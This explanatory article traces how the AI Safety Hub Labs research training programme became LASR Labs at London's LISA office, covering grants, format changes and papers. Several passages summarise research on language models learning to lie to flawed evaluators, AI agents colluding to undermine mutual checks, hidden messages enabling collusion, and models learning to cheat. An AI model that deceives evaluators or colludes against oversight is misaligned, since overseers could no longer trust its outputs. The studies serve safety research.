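# The change from AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR Labs in London

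## What was AI Safety Hub Labs?

AI Safety Hub Labs was a British research training programme in which small teams of early-career researchers spent twelve weeks on an AI safety project, each under a more experienced supervisor. In April 2024 it reopened as London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, with full-time places at the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre. In *Apply to LASR Labs* (2024), the call for applicants to that round, the organisers described the programme as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs".

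AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers in the field study how to test and train these systems and how to find out what goes on inside them. To get a research job, newcomers need to show that they can do research, and they usually learn by working under an experienced researcher. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall in *April 2023*, a payout report of the grantmaker Long-Term Future Fund, that such openings were scarce when MATS began. MATS is a larger programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. Before it existed, many people found a mentor by cold email or through a contact made at a conference.

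A short programme lets people apply through a form instead of sending cold emails. Participants get to try the work and, with luck, produce a paper they can show an employer. The supervisor gets several people to work on a project that might otherwise wait, while the organisers handle recruiting and management. The organisers of Labs said their original motive was to empower people to start working on AI safety research, and that the quality of the papers pleasantly surprised them.

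### Oxford beginnings

The name "Labs" goes back to a student group at Oxford. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022), a post on an online forum, the founders wrote that they had started the group "in January" and had since run speaker events, socials, reading courses and supervised research projects, which they called "Labs". They gave no year, but a weekly forum summary for 19–25 September 2022 lists the post, which makes it January 2022. The group was OxAI Safety Hub, and the founders thought that launching it as part of an existing AI group, and not as part of an effective altruism group, had worked well. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and much early funding for AI safety came from its donors.)

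The founders argued for the projects on the grounds that each took little of an expert supervisor's time, about one hour a week by their estimate. They said this would matter most if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. The group was under nine months old, and the founders gave no figures for Labs comparable to those they reported for their nine speaker events (between 24 and 73 attendees) and their reading course (65 sign-ups).

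The founders later added a note at the top of the post saying that they no longer endorsed everything in it and that their objectives and thinking had changed "significantly". The post summarised a longer document, which they also made private. They did not specify which views they had dropped. These may include the group's working objective, to increase the number and quality of technical people pursuing careers in AI safety research, since they had already written in a footnote that they were reconsidering it. They seem to have kept the model of small teams under a part-time supervisor, because the 2023 round used it.

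It is less clear how the student group and the organisation AI Safety Hub were related, but several facts link them. The contact address in the founders' note is an "oxford" mailbox at AI Safety Hub's domain, which suggests Oxford may have been one branch of something wider. Both bodies ran supervised projects under the name "Labs". Julia Karbing, AI Safety Hub's first director, received a grant in 2022 specifically for projects by Oxford students.

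However, their main funder treated them as two grantees. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, filed its first support for AI Safety Hub under risks from advanced AI. It filed its grant for OxAI Safety Hub under community building and gave the money to a different person, Catherine Brewer. The student side also had its own later history. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) dates its start to summer 2024, when the former OxAI Safety and Governance team became an independent organisation. Labs had already reopened in London by then.

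Most likely, AI Safety Hub grew out of the Oxford group or developed alongside it, and used the Labs model in a programme that recruited more widely, while the students kept their own group. It is unclear from the founders' post and the grant notices whether one body was ever formally part of the other.

### The 2022 grants

The earliest recorded funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal and colleagues list a $60,000 grant to Karbing, decided in June 2022, for paid internships in which promising Oxford students would try supervised AI safety research.

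Open Philanthropy provided more support, recommending two grants totalling $203,959 to AI Safety Hub, which it called "a new organization" that would work on movement building in the field. The grants were to cover initial development costs and the hiring of several contractors for AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy was already supporting the director, Karbing, through its Century Fellowship for people early in their careers. A later notice refers to support for AI Safety Hub in September 2022, presumably these grants.

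In that later notice, Open Philanthropy recommended £37,359 for the programme itself, which it called "Safety Labs". The programme would match students with mentors while the students researched questions in AI safety. Open Philanthropy said only that the grant followed the September support, so it may date from late 2022 or from 2023.

The grant to Brewer for OxAI Safety Hub was much smaller, at £10,540. Open Philanthropy converted it at about $1.10 to the pound, which suggests it did so in the autumn of 2022, when sterling was unusually weak.

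Nearly all of this funding traces back to Open Philanthropy. It provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so the grant from that fund also depended on it in part. Open Philanthropy also recommended £21,200 for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a multi-week programme that would pair students with experienced supervisors, much like the Oxford programme.

### The 2023 round

The last round under the old name ran in the summer of 2023. Teams were meant to have three to five people, and the 22 participants formed five teams of four or five. Each team had one supervisor, and AI Safety Hub managed the projects. Participants worked part-time or full-time for twelve weeks towards a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop paper. Labs was about a third the size of MATS's *Summer 2023* cohort, which had 60 fellows and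 15 mentors. The two programmes had a similar number of participants per senior researcher.

Nobody received a stipend. The organisers attributed this to "funding constraints" without naming a funder, but the timing fits a wider funding shortage. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of this kind, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants. By July 2023 the fund held just under $1 million in reserve, roughly what it had been spending each month that spring. An unpaid summer also limits applicants to people who can afford one or can fit the work around a job or a degree, which may be one reason for the part-time option.

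The five projects covered a good deal of ground:

- Francis Rhys Ward's team studied deception in language models. When the team trained models on rewards from an evaluator with systematic errors, the models learned to lie, and larger models learned to aim their lies at the cases the evaluator got wrong.
- Lewis Hammond's team worked on collusion between learning agents.
- Nandi Schoots's team examined Contrast Consistent Search, a method for reading off from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. The team found a different training objective that produces similar probes, though tuning it still required labelled data, which the original method was meant to avoid.
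- Joar Skalse's team compared 17 ways of writing down a task for a reinforcement learning system (one that learns by trial and reward) and ranked them by which tasks each can express.
- Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team tested what language models come to rely on when reward-based training follows their initial training. The models leaned on features that were already easy to extract. The largest model in the tests was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, small even for 2023.

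"Early-career" and "experienced" were relative terms in the 2023 round, and at least some of the people in it were already involved in the field. Ward was a doctoral student at Imperial College London, with small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund towards the PhD. Felix Hofstätter, a participant on Ward's team, had received $25,383 from the same fund the previous November for six months of research on how AI systems might manipulate people.

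### One project: collusion between learning agents

In one twelve-week project, Hammond's team studied how AI systems might learn to collude. The team expected companies to deploy more and more programs that learn as they go, and expected those programs to interact. Some might then learn to profit jointly at other people's expense. The organisers added that several proposals for making AI safe rely on one system to check or challenge another, and that these could fail if the two learn to collude.

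The team first had to define collusion. Earlier work had dealt with narrow settings, but *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines it for partially observable stochastic games, a very general framework. At each step of such a game, each player sees only part of the world's state and chooses an action, and the actions together determine everyone's reward and the next state. Both a pricing market and a pair of AI systems checking each other's work fit this description.

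The team then asked how a designer could change a game so that players no longer gain from colluding, and tested its answers on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a textbook version of that game, with numbers that are not the team's, two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns 3; if both choose low, each earns 1. If only one chooses low, that seller earns 5 and the other earns nothing. On any single day, the low price earns a seller more whatever the rival does, so both choose it and customers benefit.

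Repetition changes this, because the sellers can now punish each other. Suppose each seller keeps the price high until the other undercuts, then charges the low price forever. If a seller values tomorrow's income at a fraction δ of today's, keeping the price high forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while undercutting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it high is at least as good whenever δ ≥ 1/2. Sellers who care enough about the future will therefore keep the price high, and customers will pay more.

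A market designer can change that calculation by rewarding undercutting. A bonus of 4 raises the payoff for undercutting from 5 to 9, and the sellers can then sustain the high price only if δ ≥ 3/4. The designer can also hide each seller's prices from the other, which makes it harder to know when to punish. The team took this general approach, intervening on different elements of the game, and proposed three mechanisms that provably reduce collusion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

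Learning programs do not sit down and solve for δ, however, so the team also ran simulations with independent Q-learning agents. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each move it corrects the estimate by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ possible there, and α sets the size of the correction. "Independent" means that each program learns only from its own experience and treats the other player as part of the scenery. The simulations supported the theory.

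The paper earned a spotlight at a workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and are usually easier to get into. The proofs cover a game with two players and two moves, which is much simpler than the economic and military systems that motivated the project. The organisers listed more complex games and the cost of the interventions as future work.

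Later papers have taken up related questions. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for collusion between Q-learners, which had mostly been seen in simulations, in the same game the team had used. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies language models and cites the team's paper. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) calls behaviour collusive if the players sustain it by threat of punishment and it leaves a third party with less total welfare over time than if each player simply played its best response in every round. That paper still assumes, based on experiments, that Q-learners converge on such threats. The team's general definition and three remedies tested in a toy game were a respectable result for four people in one summer.

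### Where the 2023 teams worked

The organisers did not say where the 2023 teams worked. The teams cannot have started at LISA, because MATS, whose leaders helped to found the centre, dates it to September 2023, when a twelve-week summer round would have been finished or close to it. The programme's roots were in Oxford, but Ward was studying in London, and unpaid participants who could choose to work part-time had little reason to move to either city. A mixture of remote and local work seems likely, though nothing the organisers published about the round confirms it.

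The 2024 round required participants to work full-time in one London office, and the organisers' description of the 2023 round includes no such requirement. This is not enough to say that the programme "relocated" from Oxford to London in 2024.

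## Why did the programme become LASR Labs, and who took it on?

The organisers do not seem to have published a reason for the new name or the London base. *Apply to LASR Labs* announces both but does not explain them. AI Safety Hub, its first director Julia Karbing, and Charlie Griffin and Erin Robertson, who ran the first London round, do not seem to have made any other public statement about the change. The order of events suggests an explanation. A shared office for AI safety groups had just opened in London, the programme was looking for organisers, and Robertson already worked for a London non-profit that was expanding its work on AI safety.

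### From November 2023 to July 2024

LISA opened in September 2023. On 8 November Griffin posted the results of that summer's round on an online forum. In the same post AI Safety Hub asked for supervisors and organisers for "the Labs 2024 programme", without indicating that the programme would be renamed or moved. Griffin's next post about the programme, on 9 April 2024, was the call for applicants to LASR Labs. People had about two weeks to apply, and the first London round began on 1 July.

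The organisers therefore probably settled on the name and the base over that winter. In November they were still looking for people to run the next round. By April they had an office and a timetable but were still choosing projects and supervisors.

The organisers presented LASR Labs as the same programme under another name. In the April call, they referred to the 2023 participants as "the previous cohort" and cited that cohort's papers and later jobs as reasons to apply. The new name kept "Labs", added London and dropped AI Safety Hub. The organisers may simply have wanted a name that matched the new location, but they would also have needed a new name if AI Safety Hub was no longer in charge. The contact address in the call was at a new LASR Labs domain, whereas Griffin's November post had linked to AI Safety Hub's website.

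The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes a different LASR, a public-private partnership that the UK government launched in November 2024, seven months after LASR Labs announced its name.

### The office at LISA

LISA rents desks to AI safety researchers and tries to build a research community among them. Its team, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, described the centre in a launch post that probably dates from early 2024, since it looks back on 2023. Residents had access to the office at any hour, lunch, dinner, meeting rooms, and help with immigration and housing. Visiting speakers had included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. A few short-term visitors paid nothing, while long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances.

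The team also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and manages grants for a group that has no legal entity of its own. This could have helped a small programme like Labs, but the organisers did not say whether they used it.

Fox and colleagues argued that researchers get less done alone and that ordinary offices suit them badly. In a general coworking space, they may not be able to talk freely about sensitive work, and they may have nobody nearby to help set up a machine learning library or spend ten minutes looking for flaws in an idea. New organisations also have to find co-founders and set up a legal structure before they can accept a grant. The team gave no measurements to support these claims, but the details seem to come from experience.

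The centre also planned to host established training programmes for part of each year. That arrangement suits a programme that needs desks for only twelve weeks and so has little reason to rent its own office.

The launch post named several organisations and programmes already working there:

- Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour
- Leap Labs, a company that studies how AI models work internally
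- BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety
- ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that AI safety research requires
- the extension phase of MATS, for participants who continue their projects after the main programme

AI Safety Hub was not on the list. That does not rule out an early connection, because Labs had no participants to house between the end of the 2023 round and July 2024. Still, nothing in the launch post suggests that Labs' organisers helped to set up the centre.

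They may well have known someone who did. James Fox, listed first on LISA's team, was its research director and had taken a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, where Alessandro Abate was one of his supervisors, according to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*. The University of Oxford's *Charlie Griffin* lists Griffin as a doctoral student in the same department, also under Abate. Griffin could have heard about the new office through this connection, but it does not show how the programme ended up there.

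Labs and LISA also shared a funder. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that compiles grant records, lists $237,000 in general support for LISA from Open Philanthropy in November 2023.

### Reasons for choosing London

Fox and colleagues argued that London was a good place for AI safety research. They said it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. London also had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California. The UK government had hosted the first AI safety summit, set up an AI Safety Institute and introduced favourable immigration rules for researchers. Policy-makers and researchers in London were within half an hour of one another, and the city was easy to reach from the rest of Europe and the US.

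The team was asking for donations in the same post, so it had an incentive to make London sound good. It was also mostly comparing London with the Bay Area. Labs was already a British programme with roots in Oxford, and several of these arguments do not favour London over Oxford. For example, British immigration rules are the same in both cities. The organisers of LASR Labs did not put much emphasis on visas either. In April 2024 they told participants without the right to work in the UK to arrange their own visas, and offered help such as letters of recommendation.

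Oxford also had an office of this general kind, Trajan House, which Fox and colleagues named as a similar centre they hoped to work with. London was therefore not the only place where the organisers could find a free desk near other people in the field.

London's advantages over Oxford were the AI companies, the government and the groups at LISA. The programme already had a link to government, since three people from the 2023 round were working at the AI Safety Institute by April 2024. The groups at LISA probably mattered more. The organisers named Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and Leap Labs in the first paragraph of the April call, and also promised guest sessions, talks and networking events at the office. This is the closest they came to giving a reason in 2024. It is good evidence of what they thought would attract applicants, but it may not have been their original motive.

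Other programmes, including the nine-week fellowship that Pivotal Research ran from LISA in early 2025, also told applicants that they could build a network in London's AI safety community.

The neighbours turned out to be useful. By October 2024, LASR Labs listed Apollo Research among the places its supervisors had come from. One participant in the first London round praised the office for its "inspiring ideas, presentations, and future career opportunities", although the organisers chose which comments to publish. Callum McDougall, who sat on LISA's advisory board when the centre launched, later supervised a LASR team. So did Felix Hofstätter, who had taken part in the 2023 round and then joined Apollo.

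The programme has also stayed at LISA. According to its call for the January to April 2027 round, LASR Labs still places participants there, where the neighbours now include the journalism organisation Tarbell and the policy institute IAPS. The organisers have had plenty of chances to leave since 2024, which suggests they didn't take the space only because it was available.

A shortage of money would not on its own have pushed the programme towards a full-time base in London, where a summer is expensive and LISA charged many of its users. But the 2023 round was unpaid for lack of funds, which gave the organisers good reason to look for a new arrangement and might have pushed them towards a host with staff, an office and a steady funder. A programme with that backing would also be easier to support than one still advertising for organisers. Open Philanthropy has not given this as a reason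 for its later grants, so it remains a guess.

### Griffin, Robertson and Arcadia Impact

Griffin is the person who most clearly links the old programme to the new one, having posted the 2023 results, the April 2024 call and, on 4 October 2024, the call for the next round. A participant in the first London round thanked "Erin and Charlie" for finding research mentors with well-planned projects and for introducing the main ideas in the first week.

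The October call also advertised for a programme manager, which suggests that the two organisers wanted help or one was stepping back. Griffin's later forum posts are mostly about AI control, the study of how to safely use AI systems that may be working against their users.

Robertson came from the London side. According to Coefficient Giving's *Erin Robertson*, she founded and co-directed Arcadia Impact, ran LASR Labs there, and left after three and a half years to join Coefficient Giving in May 2026. So she must have started at Arcadia in about late 2022, well before LASR Labs existed. She had studied maths and philosophy at Bristol and run the university's effective altruism group.

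Arcadia Impact announced its name around the start of January 2024, after more than a year as London EA Hub (LEAH). At the time, it supported effective altruism groups at four London universities and ran a coworking space, which kept the LEAH name. Its Safe AI London project helped students and young professionals find careers in AI safety through reading groups, machine learning training and short research projects. The project is separate from LISA, although the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* gives LISA's legal name as Safe AI London Ltd.

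The announcement did not mention Labs. When a reader asked how Arcadia was related to LISA, Arcadia replied, "We aren't connected in any official capacity," and said the two had not worked on any projects together. It explained that its events were for people new to AI safety, while LISA was more for people already doing the research.

People could discover AI safety in Arcadia's reading groups, but for serious research experience Arcadia had to send them to outside programmes such as MATS. It was advertising for a head of AI safety whose duties would include "designing programmes for more advanced students". Labs, a supervised research programme that had already produced one round of papers, would have met much of that need without anyone having to design a programme from scratch. It is unknown whether Arcadia saw Labs this way, but within about three months the contact address for LASR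 Labs included Robertson's first name.

Arcadia's other co-director, Joe Hardie, had started an effective altruism group at the University of Sussex and entered the field when Open Philanthropy was funding people to build such communities full-time. In an interview with Gaspar that appears to date from 2025, Hardie said Arcadia had seven full-time staff. Robertson spent most of her time on LASR Labs, Brandon Riggs also worked on it, and Hardie worked on operations.

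Hardie also explained why Arcadia's research programme was not in LEAH, Arcadia's own coworking space. LEAH was smaller and cheaper than LISA, and usually did not have room for large programmes. This explains why a London organisation chose one London office over the other, but not why the programme came to London.

Arcadia took charge between January 2024, when it did not list the programme, and October 2024, when it received a grant that covered the programme. April is the most likely month, because by then one of Arcadia's founders was helping to run the programme under its new name. However, neither the April call nor the October one mentions Arcadia, so Robertson and Griffin may have run the first London round with some independence, and Arcadia may have absorbed the programme afterwards.

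It is also unclear what became of AI Safety Hub. It does not appear to have announced that it was closing, merging or handing over its programme, and Karbing's part in the decision is unknown. The organisation may have wound down once Labs left, or continued for a while without its best-known project. The April call mentions AI Safety Hub only when giving the programme's former name.

### Grants from 2024 on

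Open Philanthropy recommended £230,010 to LASR Labs for what it called an "AI safety fellowship program". The award date is uncertain. Open Philanthropy converted the sum at about $1.26 to the pound, a rate sterling was near several times between late 2023 and early 2025. Spring 2024 seems most likely, because the programme had just taken its new name and was preparing for July, and after October LASR's funding came as part of a larger grant to Arcadia.

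The sum was about six times the £37,359 that Open Philanthropy had given AI Safety Hub for the same programme. Open Philanthropy converted that earlier grant at about $1.27 to the pound, a rate sterling did not reach between the September 2022 support and about May 2023, so the money probably came through shortly before the 2023 round at the earliest. Split among 22 participants, it would have been about £1,700 each for the whole summer, before paying any organisers, which helps explain why there were no stipends.

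Open Philanthropy also moved the programme from its category for risks from advanced AI to its category for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. It put its support for Arcadia in the same category. When it funded AI Safety Hub's programme and, later, Arcadia, it noted that it had supported each before. It didn't note this for LASR Labs, so it may have treated the programme as a new grantee.

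The larger grant, which Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact* dates to October 2024, gave Arcadia £1,256,600. Open Philanthropy said the money would support LASR, the LEAH office, effective altruism groups in London and AI safety projects including Safe AI London, but did not give a separate figure for each. The grant was worth about $1.64 million, close to the core annual budget of $1.6 million that Hardie mentioned to Gaspar, so it may have paid for about a year of everything Arcadia did.

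Hardie described Open Philanthropy as a good funder but said that relying so heavily on one funder was a risk because its priorities could change. LASR Labs had a bigger budget than Labs and the backing of a permanent organisation, but it still depended on the same source of money.

Arcadia kept growing and had more than 20 employees by the time Robertson left. It also started its own research team, which had eight people and worked closely with the alignment researchers at the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), according to draganover and Robertson's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*. Robertson is now an associate program officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that, under its former name, had funded LASR Labs.

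## What changed in the format, and did the results change?

The first London round lasted twelve weeks and used small supervised teams, as in 2023, but participants now had to work full-time at LISA. The next round added an £11,000 stipend and a thirteenth week. The table compares the terms AI Safety Hub described for 2023 with those the organisers advertised for three later rounds, the last of which is due to start on 11 January 2027.

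| | 2023 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Summer | 1 July to 20 September | 10 February to 9 May | 11 January to 9 April |
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Hours | Part-time or full-time | Full-time | Full-time | Full-time |
| Place | Not stated | LISA, London | LISA, London | LISA, London |
| Team size | 3–5 | 4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Pay | None | None mentioned | £11,000 | £15,000 |
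| Meals and travel | Not stated | Weekday lunch and dinner, travel expenses | Food and travel | Food and flights |
| Visa help | Not stated | Letters of recommendation and similar | Support with visas | Support under an official exchange scheme |
| Selection | Not stated | Form, technical test, interview | Form, work test, interview | Form, skills assessment, interview |
| Stated aim | Help early-career researchers complete an AI safety project | Publish a paper contributing to AI safety | Reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI | Reduce existential risk from advanced AI |

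The programme also went from one round a year to two, starting in 2025.

### Hours, pay and aims

The organisers did not explain why they dropped part-time work in 2024, but they listed "group accountability" among the programme's attractions, and full-time participants would get more use from a shared office. In the call for winter 2027, LASR Labs argues that a full-time team of three or four can do more rigorous research.

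The full-time rule may not have increased the work done on each paper. A 2023 team of four or five people had 48 to 60 person-weeks if everyone worked full-time, and fewer if some members worked part-time. A 2024 team of four had 44 person-weeks after spending the first week choosing projects. The rule also excluded anyone who needed to keep a job during the programme.

It is unclear whether the summer 2024 round paid its participants. In *Apply to LASR Labs*, the organisers offered travel expenses and weekday meals but did not mention a stipend. Six months later, LASR Labs included the £11,000 stipend in its call for spring 2025. The organisers had good reason to advertise a stipend if they had one, since MATS had paid its participants $30 an hour the previous winter, so they probably had no stipend to offer when people applied for the 2024 round.

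The organisers may have found money afterwards. Open Philanthropy's £230,010 grant, *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, would have covered £11,000 each for 20 people, with about £10,000 left over. But the date of the grant is uncertain, and it could equally have paid for the spring 2025 round.

The stipend was still £11,000 for summer 2026, according to LASR Labs, and rises to £15,000 for winter 2027. Over thirteen weeks, that is an increase from £44,000 to £60,000 at an annual rate. The organisers have also improved their help with visas and now offer support under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, a British visa route for temporary training and research.

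The stated aim changed twice. In April 2024 the organisers wanted papers that contributed to AI safety in general. By October they wanted to reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI, which leaves out other harms, such as those from people misusing it. By the summer 2026 round, the aim was to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This excludes lesser disasters but includes causes other than loss of control. The research may have changed less than the wording, since two of the five teams in 2023 had already justified their projects by existential risk.

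The organisers also came to expect more of applicants. In 2024 they asked for "at least some machine learning experience" and offered sessions to help people catch up. By summer 2025, LASR Labs wanted machine learning engineering experience and no longer listed those sessions.

### The opening week

Participants in the London rounds spend the first week choosing what to work on. In summer 2024, the plan was for them to learn about roughly twelve possible projects, assess them critically with the organisers' help, and say which they preferred. The organisers would then form teams based on those preferences. The round produced five papers, so if the organisers did present twelve projects, the teams did not take up most of them.

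The organisers justify this week by arguing that people usually need years to learn which projects are promising. In the winter 2027 call, they add that two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter". That seems right, and newcomers who were assigned a project would get little practice at choosing one. But a week is a short time to learn this, and participants choose only from projects that more experienced people have proposed. The organisers do not seem to have published evidence on whether the week improves participants' judgement.

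In 2024 the programme lasted twelve weeks, including the opening week, which left eleven for research. Since spring 2025 the opening week has been a separate "week 0" followed by twelve research weeks, making the programme thirteen weeks long. Participants now consider "a handful" of projects instead of about twelve.

The organisers already matched people to projects by preference before the London programme. In April 2024 they wrote that everyone in the previous round had got one of their top-rated projects. They also kept the small teams, the experienced supervisors and the goal of a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper.

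### Papers from each round

When AI Safety Hub posted its results in November 2023, NeurIPS workshops had accepted three of that summer's five papers, and two were still under review. By April 2024, the organisers counted four acceptances at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The ICLR paper was presumably one of the two that had been under review, which covered deception in language models and ways of writing down a task.

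All five summer 2024 teams had submitted papers by October, and NeurIPS workshops accepted all five. The topics included hidden messages that could let language models collude, and models that learn to cheat on a task from feedback within a conversation.

The organisers report that NeurIPS accepted 50% of the spring 2025 papers, but they do not say how many that was. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, an email on the programme's behalf, also mistakenly credited that cohort with an oral presentation, which NeurIPS gives to a small share of accepted papers. NeurIPS's *Oral 4A Language Model 2* lists the talk as "A is for Absorption", which the organisers' list places in the summer 2024 round.

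The organisers now report three papers in the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, including the oral. If the other two came from spring 2025, "50%" would mean two papers out of four. If the organisers counted the absorption paper as a spring one, as Nawab did, the 50% could mean three out of six, and the correct figure would then be two out of five.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) was one of the spring papers. The team used artificial examples to train probes, small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity, to flag conversations in which serious harm was possible. The probes also worked well on real data. In a post about the project, McKenzie and colleagues reported that probes on a model with 70 billion parameters did about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion, and took much less computation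 to run.

The organisers also mention a best paper award at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a third major conference, without naming the round. They do not seem to have published acceptance rates for summer 2025 or for either 2026 round, but some of the work is public. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an August 2026 post that extends a LASR project on activation oracles, which are language models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. In the original work, by a different group, an oracle recovered 21% of the secret words in a test, against 4% for the best alternative method. In the August post, Stefan Heimersheim, a LASR supervisor in winter 2026, and his co-authors found that oracles do much worse without a safe base model.

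### The paper on feature absorption

The absorption paper is about sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to work out what a language model represents internally. As a model processes a word, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one idea, such as "this word starts with S". Training penalizes the autoencoder for reconstructing the list inaccurately and for using too many directions.

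Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that the second penalty causes problems when one idea implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose u is the direction for "starts with S", v is the direction for everything else about "short", and both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activity for "short" is then u + v. An autoencoder with a separate direction for each idea uses both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. An autoencoder with the single direction (u + v)/√2 can use it at strength √2 and reconstruct the activity just as well, for a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined direction, and the "starts with S" direction does not activate on "short", even though the word starts with S.

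The team first produced this effect in an artificial setting with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged them as described above.

The team then looked at Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One direction in the model was a fairly good detector of words starting with S, but it did not respond to "short". A different direction, specific to that word, carried the first-letter information instead. Removing this direction made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Removing only the part that did not overlap with "starts with S" made little difference.

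The team found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model autoencoders it tested, and changing their size or sparsity did not solve the problem. A researcher who relied on a direction that seemed to track deception could therefore unknowingly miss some cases.

This was a strong result for a short programme, though some of the work may have been done outside it. The team first posted the paper in September 2024, as the round was ending, and presented it at the main conference in December 2025. Chanin was also affiliated with University College London, so the result may partly reflect whom the programme recruited.

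### Applications, feedback and careers

Joe Hardie of Arcadia told Gaspar that about 500 people had applied to the latest round, which was probably summer 2025. Applicants sent a CV and written answers, which contractors helped to review, and then took a coding test and had an interview. The number of places is not public, but if there were 20, the programme took about one applicant in 25. The organisers do not seem to have published the number of applicants for 2023, so it is hard to say how much more selective the programme became.

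Participants in the summer 2024 round rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.25 out of 10 on average. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below, was +75. The organisers did not say how many people replied. These figures could come from four people answering 10, 10, 9 and 8, or from a full cohort of twenty. MATS reported almost the same scores for its winter 2023–24 programme, 9.2 and +74. Participants evidently liked both programmes, but without a score for the 2023 round, we can't tell whether participants liked Labs more after the move.

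In 2026 the organisers began to say that 90% of alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI. They do not say how many alumni they traced, how long after the programme they checked, or what counted as work. They may have counted further training, for instance. Elstner, who took part in summer 2025, also did a project at MATS. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine other fellowships, found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards.

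Even if 90% is accurate, many of these people might have entered the field anyway. The organisers look for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, and Hardie said that most participants already understood AI safety and were fairly motivated by it. When MATS asked its participants what they might have done that winter without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor. LASR Labs has not published similar figures, but it draws applicants from much the same group.

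Some of the career success also predates the London programme. The people who had joined the AI Safety Institute and OpenAI by April 2024 came from the unpaid 2023 round. The institute opened only in November 2023, so new jobs in the field may have helped them as much as Labs did.

### Did the change help?

The workshop results are too close to show an improvement. Workshops accepted four of five papers in 2023 and all five in 2024. If each paper had an 80% chance of acceptance in both years, all five would still be accepted about a third of the time.

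The case for an improvement is stronger if we count only main-conference papers. There was apparently one from 2023, at least one from summer 2024 and probably two from spring 2025. These numbers are still tiny. If two of four papers from spring 2025 were accepted, compared with one of five from 2023, assigning the three acceptances at random among the nine papers would give spring 2025 at least two about 40% of the time.

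Timing may also explain some of the difference between the summer 2024 and spring 2025 results. The deadline for the NeurIPS 2025 main conference was in mid-May, just after the spring round ended. Summer rounds finish months after that deadline, so their teams naturally try the workshops first.

Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of moving to London. The closest comparison is between 2023 and summer 2024, if the summer 2024 round was also unpaid, but the hours, supervisors and projects changed along with the place. By spring 2025 there was a stipend, which probably brought in strong applicants who could not have afforded an unpaid summer. Later supervisors came from Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, and a good supervisor can make a large difference to a paper. Comparisons with future rounds will be even harder because the organisers now teach participants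 to automate parts of their research.

No outside assessment seems to have tested whether LASR Labs works. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, examined what 17 of them had published, including LASR Labs. None had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected.

Arcadia could do better than this with fairly little effort. It already has applicants' test and interview results, so it could compare what people who narrowly got a place and people who narrowly missed one were doing a year or two later. The two groups would have similar skills and interests, so any large gap between them would be good evidence that the programme helps. This comparison would not settle whether the 2024 move helped, because nobody ran a part-time round outside London that summer to compare it with.
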